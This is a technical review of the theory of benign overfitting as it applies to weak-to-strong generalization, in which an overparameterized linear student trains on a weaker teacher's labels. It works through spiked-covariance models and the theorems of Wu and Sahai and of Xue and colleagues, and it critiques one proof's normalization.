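# Benign overfitting to weak labels in overparameterized student models

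## Weak labels, interpolation and benign overfitting

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student model learns from the predictions of a weaker teacher model and then makes fewer mistakes than the teacher. The teacher's predictions, some of them wrong, serve as the student's training labels and are called weak labels or pseudolabels.

A student with more adjustable parameters than training examples can usually fit all of its teacher's labels exactly, which statisticians call interpolation. An interpolating student agrees with its teacher on every training input, including those where the teacher is wrong, and it often repeats the teacher's mistakes on new inputs. In some models simple enough to solve mathematically, however, the student's error on new inputs falls well below the teacher's. This is a case of benign overfitting, which means interpolating wrong labels with little or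 no harm to test error. Most of the theory of benign overfitting comes from linear regression, where the wrong labels come from random noise rather than from a teacher.

### The two-stage procedure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed the setup as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They found that large language models fine-tuned on a small model's labels almost always outperformed the small model. Theoretical work keeps their procedure but replaces the language models with models simple enough to analyze mathematically. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyze a version in which the teacher first trains on n examples with clean labels. The teacher then labels m fresh inputs, with m much larger than n, and the student trains only on those m teacher-labeled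 pairs. The teacher and student represent the same inputs with different features, which are lists of numbers that describe each input. The student has d features and is overparameterized when d exceeds m.

A third model supplies the yardstick. The strong ceiling is the performance that the student reaches when it trains on true labels. Burns and colleagues then define the performance gap recovered as

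(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a performance on new inputs. The value is 0 when the student does no better than its teacher and 1 when weak labels serve it as well as true ones. The formula works equally well with errors, since the minus signs cancel. In a regression example by Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the teacher has a mean squared error of 0.4, the student 0.16 and the ceiling almost 0. The student has closed 0.24 of a gap of 0.4, so the performance gap recovered is 0.6. Yet this student fits the teacher's outputs on the training inputs almost perfectly.

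Burns and colleagues point out that a student that agreed with its teacher on every test input would have exactly the teacher's accuracy. An interpolating student, which matches the teacher's label on every training input, can therefore outperform the teacher only if it disagrees with the teacher on some test inputs.

### Minimum-norm interpolation and the ridge penalty

A linear student computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Write X for the m × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y for the list of m weak labels and f for the list of d weights. Interpolation means Xf = y. That is m equations in d unknowns, so when d exceeds m there are infinitely many solutions, and they can behave very differently on new inputs. The theory concentrates on the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights:

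f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The matrix XXᵀ holds the inner products between pairs of training inputs. The formula gives the smallest solution, f. Any other solution can be written as f + h, where h is nonzero. Both solutions fit the labels, so Xh = 0, which means h is perpendicular to every training input. Since f is a weighted sum of training inputs, h is also perpendicular to f. The squared length of f + h is therefore the squared length of f plus that of h, which is larger than the squared length of f alone.

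Ordinary training by gradient descent arrives at the same solution if it starts from zero weights. The gradient of the squared training error is, up to a constant, Xᵀ(Xf − y), which is again a weighted sum of training inputs. Each step adds another such sum, so the weights keep the form Xᵀa for some list of m numbers a. Only one vector of that form fits all the labels, the one with a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that this is why most of the literature studies this interpolator. It also shows that under other measures of size, such as the sum of absolute weights, whether benign overfitting occurs can depend on the features being Gaussian. For classification, Wu and Sahai fit the class labels by the formula above and predict the sign of the score.

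A ridge penalty is the standard device for preventing an exact fit. It adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the squared training error, which changes the solution to

f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix. The only change is an extra λ on the diagonal of XXᵀ. With λ above zero the model stops short of its labels, and as λ shrinks to zero the minimum-norm interpolator returns. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, describe interpolation in exactly this way, as the end point of ridge regression and also of gradient descent. Halting gradient descent early acts much like a positive ridge penalty.

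### The spectrum of the features

Whether interpolation does harm depends mainly on how the features vary. For features with mean zero, the covariance matrix is Σ = E[xxᵀ], whose entries are the average products of each pair of features. Its eigenvectors are directions in feature space along which the inputs' components are uncorrelated. Its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, together called the spectrum, are the variances along those directions.

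The minimum-norm rule fits the labels using high-variance directions where it can, because these need smaller weights. Along a direction with variance 1, a weight of 1 produces predictions of typical size 1. Along a direction with variance 0.0001, the same effect takes a weight of 100. The rule minimizes the sum of squared weights, and the second weight adds 10,000 times as much to that sum as the first.

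This preference matters most under a spiked covariance, where a few directions, the favored features, have high variance and a very large number of others, the unfavored features, have low variance. Having many features would not be enough on its own. Hastie and colleagues calculated that when all d directions have the same variance, the test error becomes very large when d is close to the number of examples, then falls as d grows, either steadily or for a while, and eventually approaches the error of a model that always predicts zero. With so many directions, the minimum-norm rule spreads the true signal too thinly to be useful.

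Features can also come from a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. This layer multiplies the raw input by a random matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result to produce the features. Training adjusts only the output weights, so the model is linear regression on random features, and the formulas above apply without change. The number of random features is the width, M_T for the teacher and M_S for the student. For one class of nonlinear functions, Hastie and colleagues proved that the limiting test error of such a model equals that of a linear model with Gaussian features, which suggests that conclusions from the simpler case are not artifacts of the Gaussian assumption.

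### How low-variance directions absorb wrong labels

The smallest useful example has one signal direction and d − 1 noise directions. The first feature, z, has variance 1, and the correct label is z. Each of the other d − 1 features is independent noise with variance σ²/(d − 1), for a total variance of σ². Xue and colleagues use features of this kind, with d much larger than m² and σ² much smaller than m. Each training label is z plus an independent error of variance v.

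Consider XXᵀ first. The signal feature contributes zzᵀ, where z now stands for the list of its m training values. The noise features contribute a second matrix. Each diagonal entry of that matrix is a sum of d − 1 squares with mean σ²/(d − 1), so it comes out very close to σ². Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent noise vectors, which has mean zero and typical size σ²/√(d − 1), close to nothing when d is large. The noise features have therefore contributed almost exactly σ²I, and

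XXᵀ ≈ zzᵀ + σ²I.

This is the matrix of a ridge regression on the signal feature alone, with penalty λ = σ². Nobody imposed the penalty; the crowd of small directions supplies it. Working out the first weight gives

f₁ ≈ zᵀy / (zᵀz + σ²).

With m examples, zᵀz is about m, so the penalty multiplies the weight by about m/(m + σ²). This shrinkage is negligible when σ² is much smaller than m. The label errors affect f₁ only through their average product with z, which falls toward zero as m grows because the errors are independent of z.

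The student still fits every label, so the noise features must supply the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − f₁zᵢ on each training example i. The weights on the noise features are the sum of all m training noise vectors, each multiplied by its own rᵢ/σ². On training input i, the inner product of the noise vector with itself is about σ², which cancels the 1/σ² in the weights, so the noise features supply all of rᵢ. A new input has its own noise vector, nearly perpendicular to all the training ones, and the noise features add a term to its prediction with variance of about mv/(d − 1).

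For example, with m = 1,000 examples, ten million noise features, σ² = 10 and label errors of variance 0.25, the weight f₁ is about 0.99, where the ideal is 1. The noise features shift the prediction by about 0.5 on a training input, which is enough to reproduce the wrong label, but by only about 0.005 on a new input. The student's squared error in predicting the correct label is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the labels it fitted exactly.

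The ridge-like effect also occurs outside this example. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) proves that adding q pure-noise features, each of variance λ/q, to a regression acts like a ridge penalty λ. Real data can also have enough low-variance directions to produce the effect without added features. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, report that adding an explicit penalty to the implicit one may not help, and that the best explicit penalty can even be negative. Hastie and colleagues find that plain interpolation can be optimal when the signal lies along the leading eigenvectors, but that a well-chosen positive penalty always does better when the signal has no particular alignment with them.

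### The conditions of Bartlett and colleagues

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which spectra permit this in general. Their answer uses two measures of how many directions remain once the k largest have been set aside:

r(k) = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …) / μₖ₊₁

R(k) = (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …)² / (μₖ₊₁² + μₖ₊₂² + …)

Both are effective ranks. If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both simply count them, and if a few dominate, both are small. Next, let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a fixed multiple of the number of training examples m. This k* divides the spectrum into large directions, which the regression estimates in the usual way, and a tail that behaves like the ridge penalty above. Up to constant factors, the label noise adds

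v · (k*/m + m/R(k*))

to the test error. The first term is the familiar cost of estimating k* weights from m noisy examples, and the second is the noise that leaks out of the tail. With the largest eigenvalue fixed at 1, overfitting is benign when three ratios go to zero as m grows:

- r(0)/m, so that the total variance is small relative to the sample and the implicit penalty does not crush the signal;
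- k*/m, so that few directions count as large;
- m/R(k*), so that the tail contains many more directions than there are examples, with roughly comparable variances.

These conditions are sufficient and, apart from a logarithmic factor in the first, also necessary. In the example with one signal direction, r(0) is 1 + σ², k* is 1 and R(1) is d − 1. The formula then gives v(1/m + m/(d − 1)), whose two terms are the noise in f₁ and the leakage from the noise features, as computed above. At the other extreme, Bartlett and colleagues consider as many features as examples, all with equal variance. There is then no tail of low-variance features to absorb the label noise, so the excess error stays above a constant however large the sample.

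These conditions are hard to meet together, since the tail has to be long and flat while its sum stays small. Few fixed spectra with infinitely many directions satisfy them. Among eigenvalues that decay like k^(−α) times a power of log k, only α = 1 works, and only if the logarithmic factor makes the sum finite. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite and grows with the sample size. Even a rapidly decaying spectrum then becomes benign if every direction receives a little extra variance, provided that the dimension grows faster than m and the total added variance is much less than m but not exponentially small. In this theory, benign overfitting therefore occurs mostly in very high dimensions, and the models of weak-to-strong generalization that use it take d much larger than m.

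### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Much of the overfitting that practitioners see falls between harmless and ruinous. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by the limit of their test error as a training set with noisy labels grows without bound.

| Type | Limit in regression | Limit in classification with K classes | Examples |
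|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest achievable error | the lowest achievable error | kernel regression with a ridge penalty |
| Tempered | finite, but above the lowest | above the lowest, below chance level | predicting the label of the nearest training input |
| Catastrophic | infinite | chance level, 1 − 1/K | random-feature regression with as many features as examples |

In kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite list of features, whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic depends on the ridge penalty and on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. With no ridge penalty and a kth eigenvalue that decays like k^(−α) for some α above 1, overfitting is tempered, and the noise adds (α − 1)v to the lowest achievable error, where v is the noise variance. If the eigenvalues decay faster than any such power, as they do for the widely used Gaussian kernel,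 overfitting tends to be catastrophic. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes overfitting benign in all these cases. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with it closely.

Mallinar and colleagues also trained image classifiers on data with a known share of flipped labels. Networks trained until they interpolated showed tempered overfitting: their test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and a larger training set did not remove the effect. Networks stopped early came close to benign overfitting. These findings do not contradict Bartlett and colleagues, because the kernel results and these experiments hold the dimension of the data fixed while the number of examples grows. They do suggest that benign overfitting in the strict sense is the exception for practical networks, at least on the moderate-sized datasets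 tested.

The classification depends only on predictions for new inputs. Interpolating models of all three types fit the same wrong labels, and *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) puts this in terms of information: benign and tempered interpolators store equally many bits of label noise but differ in how much of it shows in their predictions on new inputs. Tempered overfitting can be enough for a student to beat its teacher. If the teacher's errors were independent noise of variance v, its squared error would be v, while a student with the power-law spectrum above would have a squared error of (α − 1)v, which is lower whenever α is below 2.

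### Why weak labels are harder than random noise

That calculation assumes independent errors, but a teacher's errors depend on the input. The teacher is a fixed function, so it makes the same mistake every time on the same input and similar mistakes on similar inputs. Burns and colleagues describe such errors as "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform label noise. They add that with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered of zero.

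Suppose the label error in the one-signal example comes from a teacher's error e(x) instead of being random. The weight f₁ still depends on the average product of the error and the signal feature, but this average now converges to E[z·e(x)], which need not be zero. If it is not zero, the student learns a wrong weight on its most important feature, and additional weak labels only make the estimate of that wrong weight more precise. The noise features cannot correct it, because they fit only the part of the labels that the signal feature leaves unexplained.

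The example by Xue and colleagues contains errors of both kinds. Their student's signal feature is the correct label z itself. The teacher's signal feature mixes z with an independent disturbance ζ, and in the case with errors of 0.4 and 0.16 the teacher's predictions come to about 0.6z + 0.49ζ. The teacher's error is therefore −0.4z + 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student has no feature related to ζ. It fits that part of the weak labels with its low-variance directions, and on new inputs the 0.24 disappears. The part −0.4z lies exactly along its signal feature, so the student adopts it and keeps an error of 0.16. (A classifier that used only the sign of the prediction would lose nothing here, since 0.6z and z have the same sign. How much harm an inherited error does also depends on the measure.)

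In this example the student removes only the error that it cannot represent, and for that student ζ is effectively random noise. Wu and Sahai consider such cases comparatively easy and exclude them by assuming that the teacher's features are a rescaled subset of the student's, so some set of student weights reproduces the teacher's predictions on every input. When m is far above d, they expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher. When d exceeds m, many solutions fit the training labels, and the one with minimum norm need not be the one that copies the teacher. Under suitable spectra, they prove that the student's error approaches zero while the teacher's own labels are barely more accurate than random guesses.

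## The view that the feature spectrum makes interpolation harmless

A minimum-norm interpolator needs relatively few examples to learn the part of its labels that lies along high-variance features, and many more to learn the part that lies along low-variance ones. Wu and Sahai use this difference to explain weak-to-strong generalization. In their model, the correct label depends on one high-variance feature, while the teacher's mistakes come mostly from low-variance features. The student fits every weak label exactly, but its predictions on new inputs reflect the correct part of those labels and very little of the error.

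### Features with two levels of variance

Both models have Gaussian features with mean zero and a spiked covariance that contains only two different variances. Three exponents describe how the student's features change as n, the number of clean labels, grows:

- the student has d = n^p features, with p above 1;
- s = n^r of these features are favored, with r at least 0 and below 1;
- the favored features together hold a share a = n^(−q) of the total variance, with q above 0 and below p − r.

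The total variance is d, so each favored feature has variance ad/s and each unfavored feature has variance (1 − a)d/(d − s), which is very close to 1. In terms of the exponents, the favored variance is about n^(p−q−r), so a larger q means weaker favoring, and the upper limit on q keeps this variance above 1.

The correct label is the sign of a single favored feature, and neither model is given that feature's identity in advance. The teacher has its own exponents p_weak, q_weak and r_weak, also measured against n. Its favored and unfavored features are subsets of the student's favored and unfavored features, respectively, and its favored features include the one that determines the correct label. The features the two models share differ only in scale, and in the intended case the teacher's favored features stand out less than the student's.

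Both stages of the two-stage training procedure use minimum-norm interpolation. There are m = n^u weak labels, each +1 or −1, with u > 1. All the results concern the limit of large n with the exponents fixed, so they compare growth rates and ignore constant factors.

### Survival and contamination

Wu and Sahai judge a trained classifier by how much of the true signal is left in its score. Let x* be the feature that determines the correct label, rescaled to variance 1. Because the features are Gaussian, the score on a new input has the form

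score = SU · x* + CN · g,

where g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of x*. SU is the survival of the true signal, and CN, the contamination, is the typical size of everything else in the score. If the label-determining feature comes first, and feature j has variance λⱼ and weight fⱼ, then

SU = √λ₁ · f₁

CN = √(λ₂f₂² + λ₃f₃² + …).

The accuracy follows from a picture. Plot x* and g as the two coordinates of a random point in the plane. The correct label changes at the line x* = 0, and the classifier's prediction changes at a line tilted away from it by an angle of arctan(CN/SU). The classifier is wrong exactly when the point falls in one of the two wedges between these lines. The points are spread evenly in all directions, so the wedges contain a share arctan(CN/SU)/π of them, which gives

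accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(SU/CN)/π.

A ratio of 0 gives 50% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. Multiplying the whole score by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so a classifier's score can shrink drastically without reducing its accuracy.

### When clean labels are enough

The ratio is easiest to calculate for a student trained on n clean labels. As in the one-signal example, the large number of unfavored features contributes roughly a constant times the identity matrix to XXᵀ, and here the constant is d. Each favored feature adds a component of size nad/s, which is μd if we write

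μ = an/s = n^(1−q−r).

When q + r is above 1, μ goes to zero and the identity part dominates. Multiplying by (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is then nearly the same as dividing by d, so the weight on each feature is the inner product of its training values with the labels, divided by d.

For the feature that determines the label, every term of this inner product is positive, and the n terms accumulate to a survival of about μ. For any other feature the terms have random signs and largely cancel, which leaves a sum of order √n rather than n. Each of the other favored features then contributes about μ/√n to the score, and all s of them together contribute μ√(s/n), since independent contributions add up as squares. The d unfavored features contribute √n/d each and √(n/d) together. Up to constants,

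SU/CN ≈ μ / (μ√(s/n) + √(n/d)).

If the other favored features were the only contamination, the ratio would be √(n/s) = n^((1−r)/2). If the unfavored features were the only contamination, it would be μ√(d/n), which equals n^(τ/2) with

τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r).

The actual ratio follows the smaller of the two. Since r is below 1, √(n/s) always grows, so accuracy approaches 100% if τ is positive and 50% if τ is negative. The same rule applies to the teacher, with its own exponents. Below, τ_strong is the student's value and τ_weak is the teacher's.

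These features violate one of the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues. Their effective rank r(0), the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, is s/a = n^(q+r), which grows faster than n when q + r exceeds 1. The implicit penalty therefore shrinks the signal so much that a regression on these features would predict values close to zero. Classification is unaffected because it depends only on the sign of the score, which shrinking doesn't change. Overfitting can thus be benign for classification on a spectrum where it would make regression fail.

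Wu and Sahai place the transition at the same point in their Theorem 3.1, but their printed formula makes accuracy improve faster. In their formula the ratio grows like n^τ, while the calculation above gives n^(min(1−r, τ)/2). The proof in their appendix covers the error rate for many classes but does not derive the binary formula, and the ratio they use in another appendix agrees with the smaller exponent. The discrepancy affects estimates of how much data is needed for a given accuracy, but not whether a student succeeds in the limit.

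### The transition under weak labels

The main result, Theorem 3.2, concerns the student trained on weak labels. It rests on these conditions:

- the correct label is the sign of one favored feature;
- the teacher's features are a rescaled subset of the student's, as described above;
- the teacher interpolates n clean labels, and the student interpolates m = n^u weak labels;
- q + r > u and q_weak + r_weak > 1;
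- u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_weak − r_weak)/2.

Under these conditions, Wu and Sahai prove that the student's test error goes to 0 if

u > q_weak + r_weak − min(1 − r, τ_strong)

and to 1/2 if u is below that value. As the number of weak labels grows past the threshold, the student passes from chance to near-perfect accuracy. Theorem 3.3 adds the condition τ_weak < 0, under which the teacher's own error goes to 1/2. Both theorems can apply to a successful student whenever p + 1 is greater than q + r + q_weak + r_weak. A larger p, which means more student features, lowers the threshold until 1 − r becomes the smaller term.

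The condition q + r > u ensures that the favored features do not stand out enough among m inputs for principal component analysis, the standard method of finding high-variance directions in unlabeled data, to recover them. The student therefore also needs the labels, even though they are barely more accurate than random guessing. The last condition on the list is a technical requirement of the proof, but Wu and Sahai believe it is close to the true limit.

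The argument depends on how much each part of the teacher's score contributes to the student's score on new inputs. Let ρ be the correlation between the teacher's score and x*. For a failing teacher, ρ is close to zero, and nearly all of the score comes from a mixture of unfavored features. The student's inputs have a variance of only about 1 along this mixture, so it contributes just m/d, even though the weak labels depend heavily on it. The true signal contributes ρμ_m, where μ_m = am/s. The factor ρ weakens this contribution, but the high variance of the favored feature strengthens it. The chance correlations from the previous calculation contribute μ_m√(s/m) + √(m/d), as they would with clean labels.

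The conditions of the theorem keep m well below d, so m/d is much smaller than √(m/d). On new inputs the teacher's systematic error therefore disturbs the student less than ordinary sampling noise does. The remaining contest is between the weakened signal and the noise:

SU/CN ≈ ρμ_m / (μ_m√(s/m) + √(m/d)).

The numerator grows in proportion to m, and both terms of the denominator grow in proportion to √m, so more weak labels raise the ratio. The student succeeds once m is large enough to make up for the small ρ.

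The student can succeed on weak labels even when both models fail on clean ones. This happens, for example, when the student has p = 1.7, q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, and the teacher has p_weak = 1.3, q_weak = 0.8 and r_weak = 0.4. Both values of τ are −0.1, so either model trained on the n clean labels performs at chance in the limit. The same student approaches perfect accuracy when trained on between n^1.3 and n^1.4 labels from this teacher, because the teacher's labels let it use many more inputs.

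### A worked example

Suppose the student has p = 1.8, q = 0.9 and r = 0.4, and the teacher has p_weak = 1.5, q_weak = 1.05 and r_weak = 0.3. Then τ_strong is 0.2 and τ_weak is −0.2, so the printed threshold is 1.35 − 0.2 = 1.15. The condition q + r > u limits u to below 1.3, which is stricter than the last condition's limit of 1.375. With n = 10,000 clean labels, the range from n^1.15 to n^1.3 is about 40,000 to 158,000 weak labels. The table gives the other quantities at this n, with constant factors ignored.

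| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 million | about 16 million |
| Favored features | about 16 | about 40 |
| Variance of a favored feature | about 4 | 100 |
| Variance of an unfavored feature | about 1 | about 1 |
| Ratio SU/CN after training on 10,000 clean labels | about 0.4 | about 2.2 |
| Accuracy after training on 10,000 clean labels | 62% | 86% |

A student given 40,000 of this teacher's labels would interpolate roughly 15,000 wrong ones. By the same theory, the student would need about n^0.8 clean labels to succeed, or 1,600 at this n, so each clean label replaces about 25 weak ones.

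The table also shows that 10,000 examples are far from the limit, where the teacher is at chance and the student is perfect. Here their accuracies are 62% and 86%. Convergence is extremely slow because the exponents ±0.2 enter the ratios only as n^(±0.1). n would have to be around 10^15 for the teacher to fall to 51%, or for the student trained on n clean labels to reach 99%. Wu and Sahai cite the rate of convergence as one reason why accuracy rises gradually in their simulations instead of jumping.

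### A mismatch in the proof

The location of the threshold depends on ρ, and the proof appears to use too small a value for it. The teacher's label is the sign of a weighted sum of features. A feature's influence on that sign is its weight times its standard deviation, so a weight of 1 on a feature of variance 4 counts for twice as much as the same weight on a feature of variance 1. In Appendix C, however, Wu and Sahai describe the teacher's labels by its list of weights alone, divided by the length of that list, and then treat the features as if they all had variance 1. This gives

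ρ ≈ n^((1 − q_weak − r_weak)/2),

and substituting that value into the student's ratio reproduces the printed threshold.

Including the standard deviations multiplies this ρ by the square root of the teacher's favored variance, n^((p_weak − q_weak − r_weak)/2). The result is

ρ ≈ n^(τ_weak/2),

which is also what the teacher's survival and contamination give directly. The threshold then becomes

u = 1 − τ_weak − min(1 − r, τ_strong),

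which is lower than the printed one by p_weak − q_weak − r_weak. In the worked example it falls from 1.15 to 1.0. The published version of the paper contains the same normalization, so the mismatch remains. The lower threshold comes from a rough calculation and nobody has proved it, but the two formulas cannot both be right.

If the lower threshold is correct, the part of Theorem 3.2 about success still holds, because a student with enough weak labels to pass the printed threshold has also passed the lower one. The part about failure would be wrong for values of u between the two. The correction also matters at realistic sizes. In the worked example with 40,000 weak labels, the student's estimated accuracy is 73% with the proof's value of ρ and 83% with the larger value. With 158,000 weak labels, the estimates are 83% and 91%. All four estimates exceed the teacher's 62%.

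Wu and Sahai's conclusion that a model cannot improve by labeling data for itself also depends on the printed threshold. By their formula, when teacher and student have the same exponents, the student succeeds on weak labels only if τ > 0, but the teacher fails only if τ < 0. With the lower threshold, this contradiction disappears. For example, a model with p = 1.6, q = 0.92 and r = 0.4 has τ = −0.04 and fails on n clean labels in the limit. By the printed formula, it would need more than n^1.36 weak labels, which is outside the permitted range of u < 1.3. The lower threshold is n^1.08, so the model would learn successfully from its own labels for u between 1.08 and 1.3.

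That outcome would fit the mechanism. Each round of training strengthens the favored part of the labels relative to the rest, whether or not the labels came from a different set of features. Wu and Sahai note a similar effect in earlier work by Mobahi and colleagues on self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own predictions and the large eigenvalues gain importance each time. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) identify another source of improvement, proving that in ridge regression a student can make up for a teacher whose penalty was too small. Wu and Sahai's claim that self-labeling cannot help is therefore their least secure conclusion.

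### Correct labels that depend on several features

The theorems assume that one favored feature determines the correct label. Spreading the label over several favored features would not be a problem by itself, because these features all have the same variance and a rotation of the axes can turn any weighted sum of them into a single feature with that variance. Problems arise when the correct label depends partly on unfavored features.

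Suppose that the correct label is the sign of the sum of one favored and one unfavored feature, each rescaled to variance 1. A student trained on many weak labels, but far fewer than it has features, learns the favored feature and almost nothing of the unfavored one. Its score follows a direction 45 degrees away from the true one, so its accuracy cannot rise above 1 − 45/180 = 75%, however large n becomes. If the favored feature instead accounts for 90% of the variance of the sum, the limit is about 90%.

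Wu and Sahai argue in Appendix G that the single-direction assumption is essentially necessary for the jump from chance to perfect accuracy. They expect that real label directions rarely line up with the eigenvectors, so the transition would be between two intermediate levels of error. They give this as a second reason that experiments do not show a performance gap recovered of 1. The arithmetic above supports the intermediate levels but only partly supports the explanation, because a student trained on the same number of clean labels would also miss the unfavored half. That would lower the strong ceiling too, so the performance gap recovered could remain close to 1.

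Alignment matters in regression as well. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) analyzes minimum-norm interpolation when one direction, the spike, has extra variance and all the others have equal variance. Whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic depends on the strength of the spike and on how closely the target aligns with it. In one version of the problem, where the linear model has the correct form, alignment improves predictions only if the spike's extra variance is more than c(c − 2) times the background variance, where c is the ratio of features to examples. With ten features per example, the threshold is 80 times the background variance.

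Wu and Sahai think their methods would extend from Gaussian features to a broader class with similarly thin tails, and also to more complicated spectra, though that would require a much longer proof. Xue and colleagues accurately describe the result as a characterization for one specific data distribution. That distribution also helps the student succeed whatever the exponents, because the correct label always lies along a favored feature and a failing teacher's errors always lie mainly along unfavored ones.

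### Many classes and soft labels

The analysis extends from two classes to many, and the number of classes can grow with the data as k = n^t. Each input belongs to exactly one class, the one whose favored feature has the largest value. A clean label is one-hot, marking the correct class as positive and every other class as negative.

One-hot labels become less useful as the number of classes grows, because each class is positive for only about one example in k. Wu and Sahai prove that a student trained on n clean one-hot labels succeeds in the limit if t is below min(1 − r, τ_strong). If t is above that threshold, the student's accuracy is of order 1/k, about the same as guessing. The threshold for the student in the worked example is t = 0.2, or only about six classes at n = 10,000.

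In a multilabel problem, an input can belong to several classes at once, and the sign of each class's feature determines whether the input belongs to it. Every example is therefore informative about every class, each class has roughly as many positives as negatives, and training splits into k nearly independent binary problems. Wu and Sahai show that a student trained on weak multilabels has the same threshold as in the binary case, even though they count a prediction as correct only if it is right for all k classes. The number of classes can grow as a power of n, because ruling out an error in every class adds only logarithmic factors. Below the threshold, the theorem shows that the error stays above some positive constant. For a small number of classes, Wu and Sahai sketch an argument that the accuracy falls to about 2^(−k), which is the accuracy of guessing each label at random. The proof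 uses the binary analysis for each class, so the doubt about the printed threshold applies here too.

Weak multilabels could also train a student for an ordinary multiclass problem. To choose the right class, the student only has to rank it above each of the others. Wu and Sahai argue, without a complete proof, that a student that succeeds on the separate binary problems will also get these comparisons right. If the argument holds, a student can sometimes fail when trained on m clean one-hot labels but succeed when trained on m weak multilabels. Each weak multilabel is less reliable, but it gives a label for every class instead of naming only one.

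Wu and Sahai take this as a reason to train students on soft labels, such as the teacher's scores for all the classes, when these are available. The benefit applies only to problems with many classes. With two classes, replacing the teacher's +1 and −1 labels with its real-valued scores changes only constant factors in their results.

### A predicted phase of imitation

With only two levels of variance, the student either succeeds or ends up guessing. Under the conditions of the theorems, it does not copy its teacher, because the teacher's errors lie along features that the student has too few examples to learn. Wu and Sahai conjecture, but have not proved, that imitation will appear if the student's features have a third, intermediate level of variance and the two models' bases line up differently. A direction unfavored for the teacher could then have intermediate variance for the student.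 If the teacher's score depends mainly on that direction, a student with enough weak labels would learn it and repeat the teacher's mistakes, even with more features than examples.

We can use the earlier estimate of the student's score to see where such a phase might begin. Let λ_F be the variance of a favored feature and λ_M the variance of the intermediate direction, both measured in the student's features. As long as the implicit penalty dominates, the true signal contributes to the student's score in proportion to ρλ_F, and the teacher's error contributes in proportion to λ_M. The student agrees with its teacher on most new inputs if λ_M is much larger than ρλ_F, but can still recover the truth if λ_M is much smaller. In the worked example, λ_F is 100 and ρ is about 0.4, so the two effects would balance when λ_M is about 40. This is consistent with Wu and Sahai's expectation that weak-to-strong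 generalization succeeds over a wider range as the intermediate variance falls.

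## The view that overlap between the two models' features decides which errors carry over

On this view, a student repeats only those teacher errors that its own well-estimated features can express. It may fit the other errors exactly in training, but they have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. In Wu and Sahai's model, for example, a failing teacher's errors lie mostly along features that the student has too few examples to learn. Xue and colleagues turn the idea into a formula for a much wider range of model pairs, based on the overlap between what the teacher's features leave out and what the student's features contain.

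### Principal and non-principal features

Xue and colleagues divide each model's features according to how closely a sample reflects the whole population. The principal part is the span of some of the covariance matrix's eigenvectors. Along these directions, the sample covariance and the average product of the features and the correct labels must both be close to their population values. Regression then finds nearly the right weights for these directions.

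The remaining directions form the non-principal part, which must satisfy three conditions:

- on the training inputs, the matrix of inner products is close to a multiple of the identity, or simply small;
- the inner products between the teacher's training inputs and the student's are small;
- the variance along every single direction is small.

If the features' effective dimension is small compared with the sample size, all of them can be principal. Under a spiked covariance with k favored features of variance 1 and unfavored features of total variance σ², the favored features are the principal ones if m is much larger than k², d is much larger than m², and σ² grows no faster than m. The unfavored features then act as a ridge penalty, as in the one-signal example.

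The limit on σ² excludes the regime that Wu and Sahai study. If we rescale their favored features to variance 1, the unfavored ones have a total variance of about n^(q+r), and their theorem requires this to grow faster than m = n^u.

### What the teacher misses and the student can express

Take the m inputs that the teacher labels. Let K_w be the m × m matrix of inner products between these inputs in the teacher's principal features, and K_s the same matrix for the student (the subscripts stand for weak and strong). Xue and colleagues define

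P_w = (K_w/m) (K_w/m + (β_w + γ_w)I)⁻¹

P_s = (K_s/m) (K_s/m + (β_s + γ_s)I)⁻¹.

β is the explicit ridge penalty, and γ is the implicit penalty from the non-principal features. Multiplying a list of m labels by one of these matrices gives the part of the labels that the model can reproduce with its principal features. Along an eigenvector of K/m with eigenvalue κ, the model reproduces a share κ/(κ + β + γ) of the labels. If β + γ = 0.01, the share is about 99% for κ = 1 but half for κ = 0.01. When the penalties are negligible, both matrices are ordinary projections.

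Now let y be the list of correct labels for the same inputs, which the student never sees. The main theorem concerns the mean squared difference, on new inputs, between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling. With high probability, and up to an error that vanishes as the samples grow, this gap equals

‖P_s(I − P_w)y/√m‖².

Read from right to left, the expression first divides y by √m, which turns squared length into an average over the m inputs. Multiplying by I − P_w removes everything the teacher can express, leaving the teacher's error with its sign reversed. Multiplying by P_s then keeps only the part of that error that the student's principal features can express. The rest of the teacher's error does not affect the student's predictions on new inputs.

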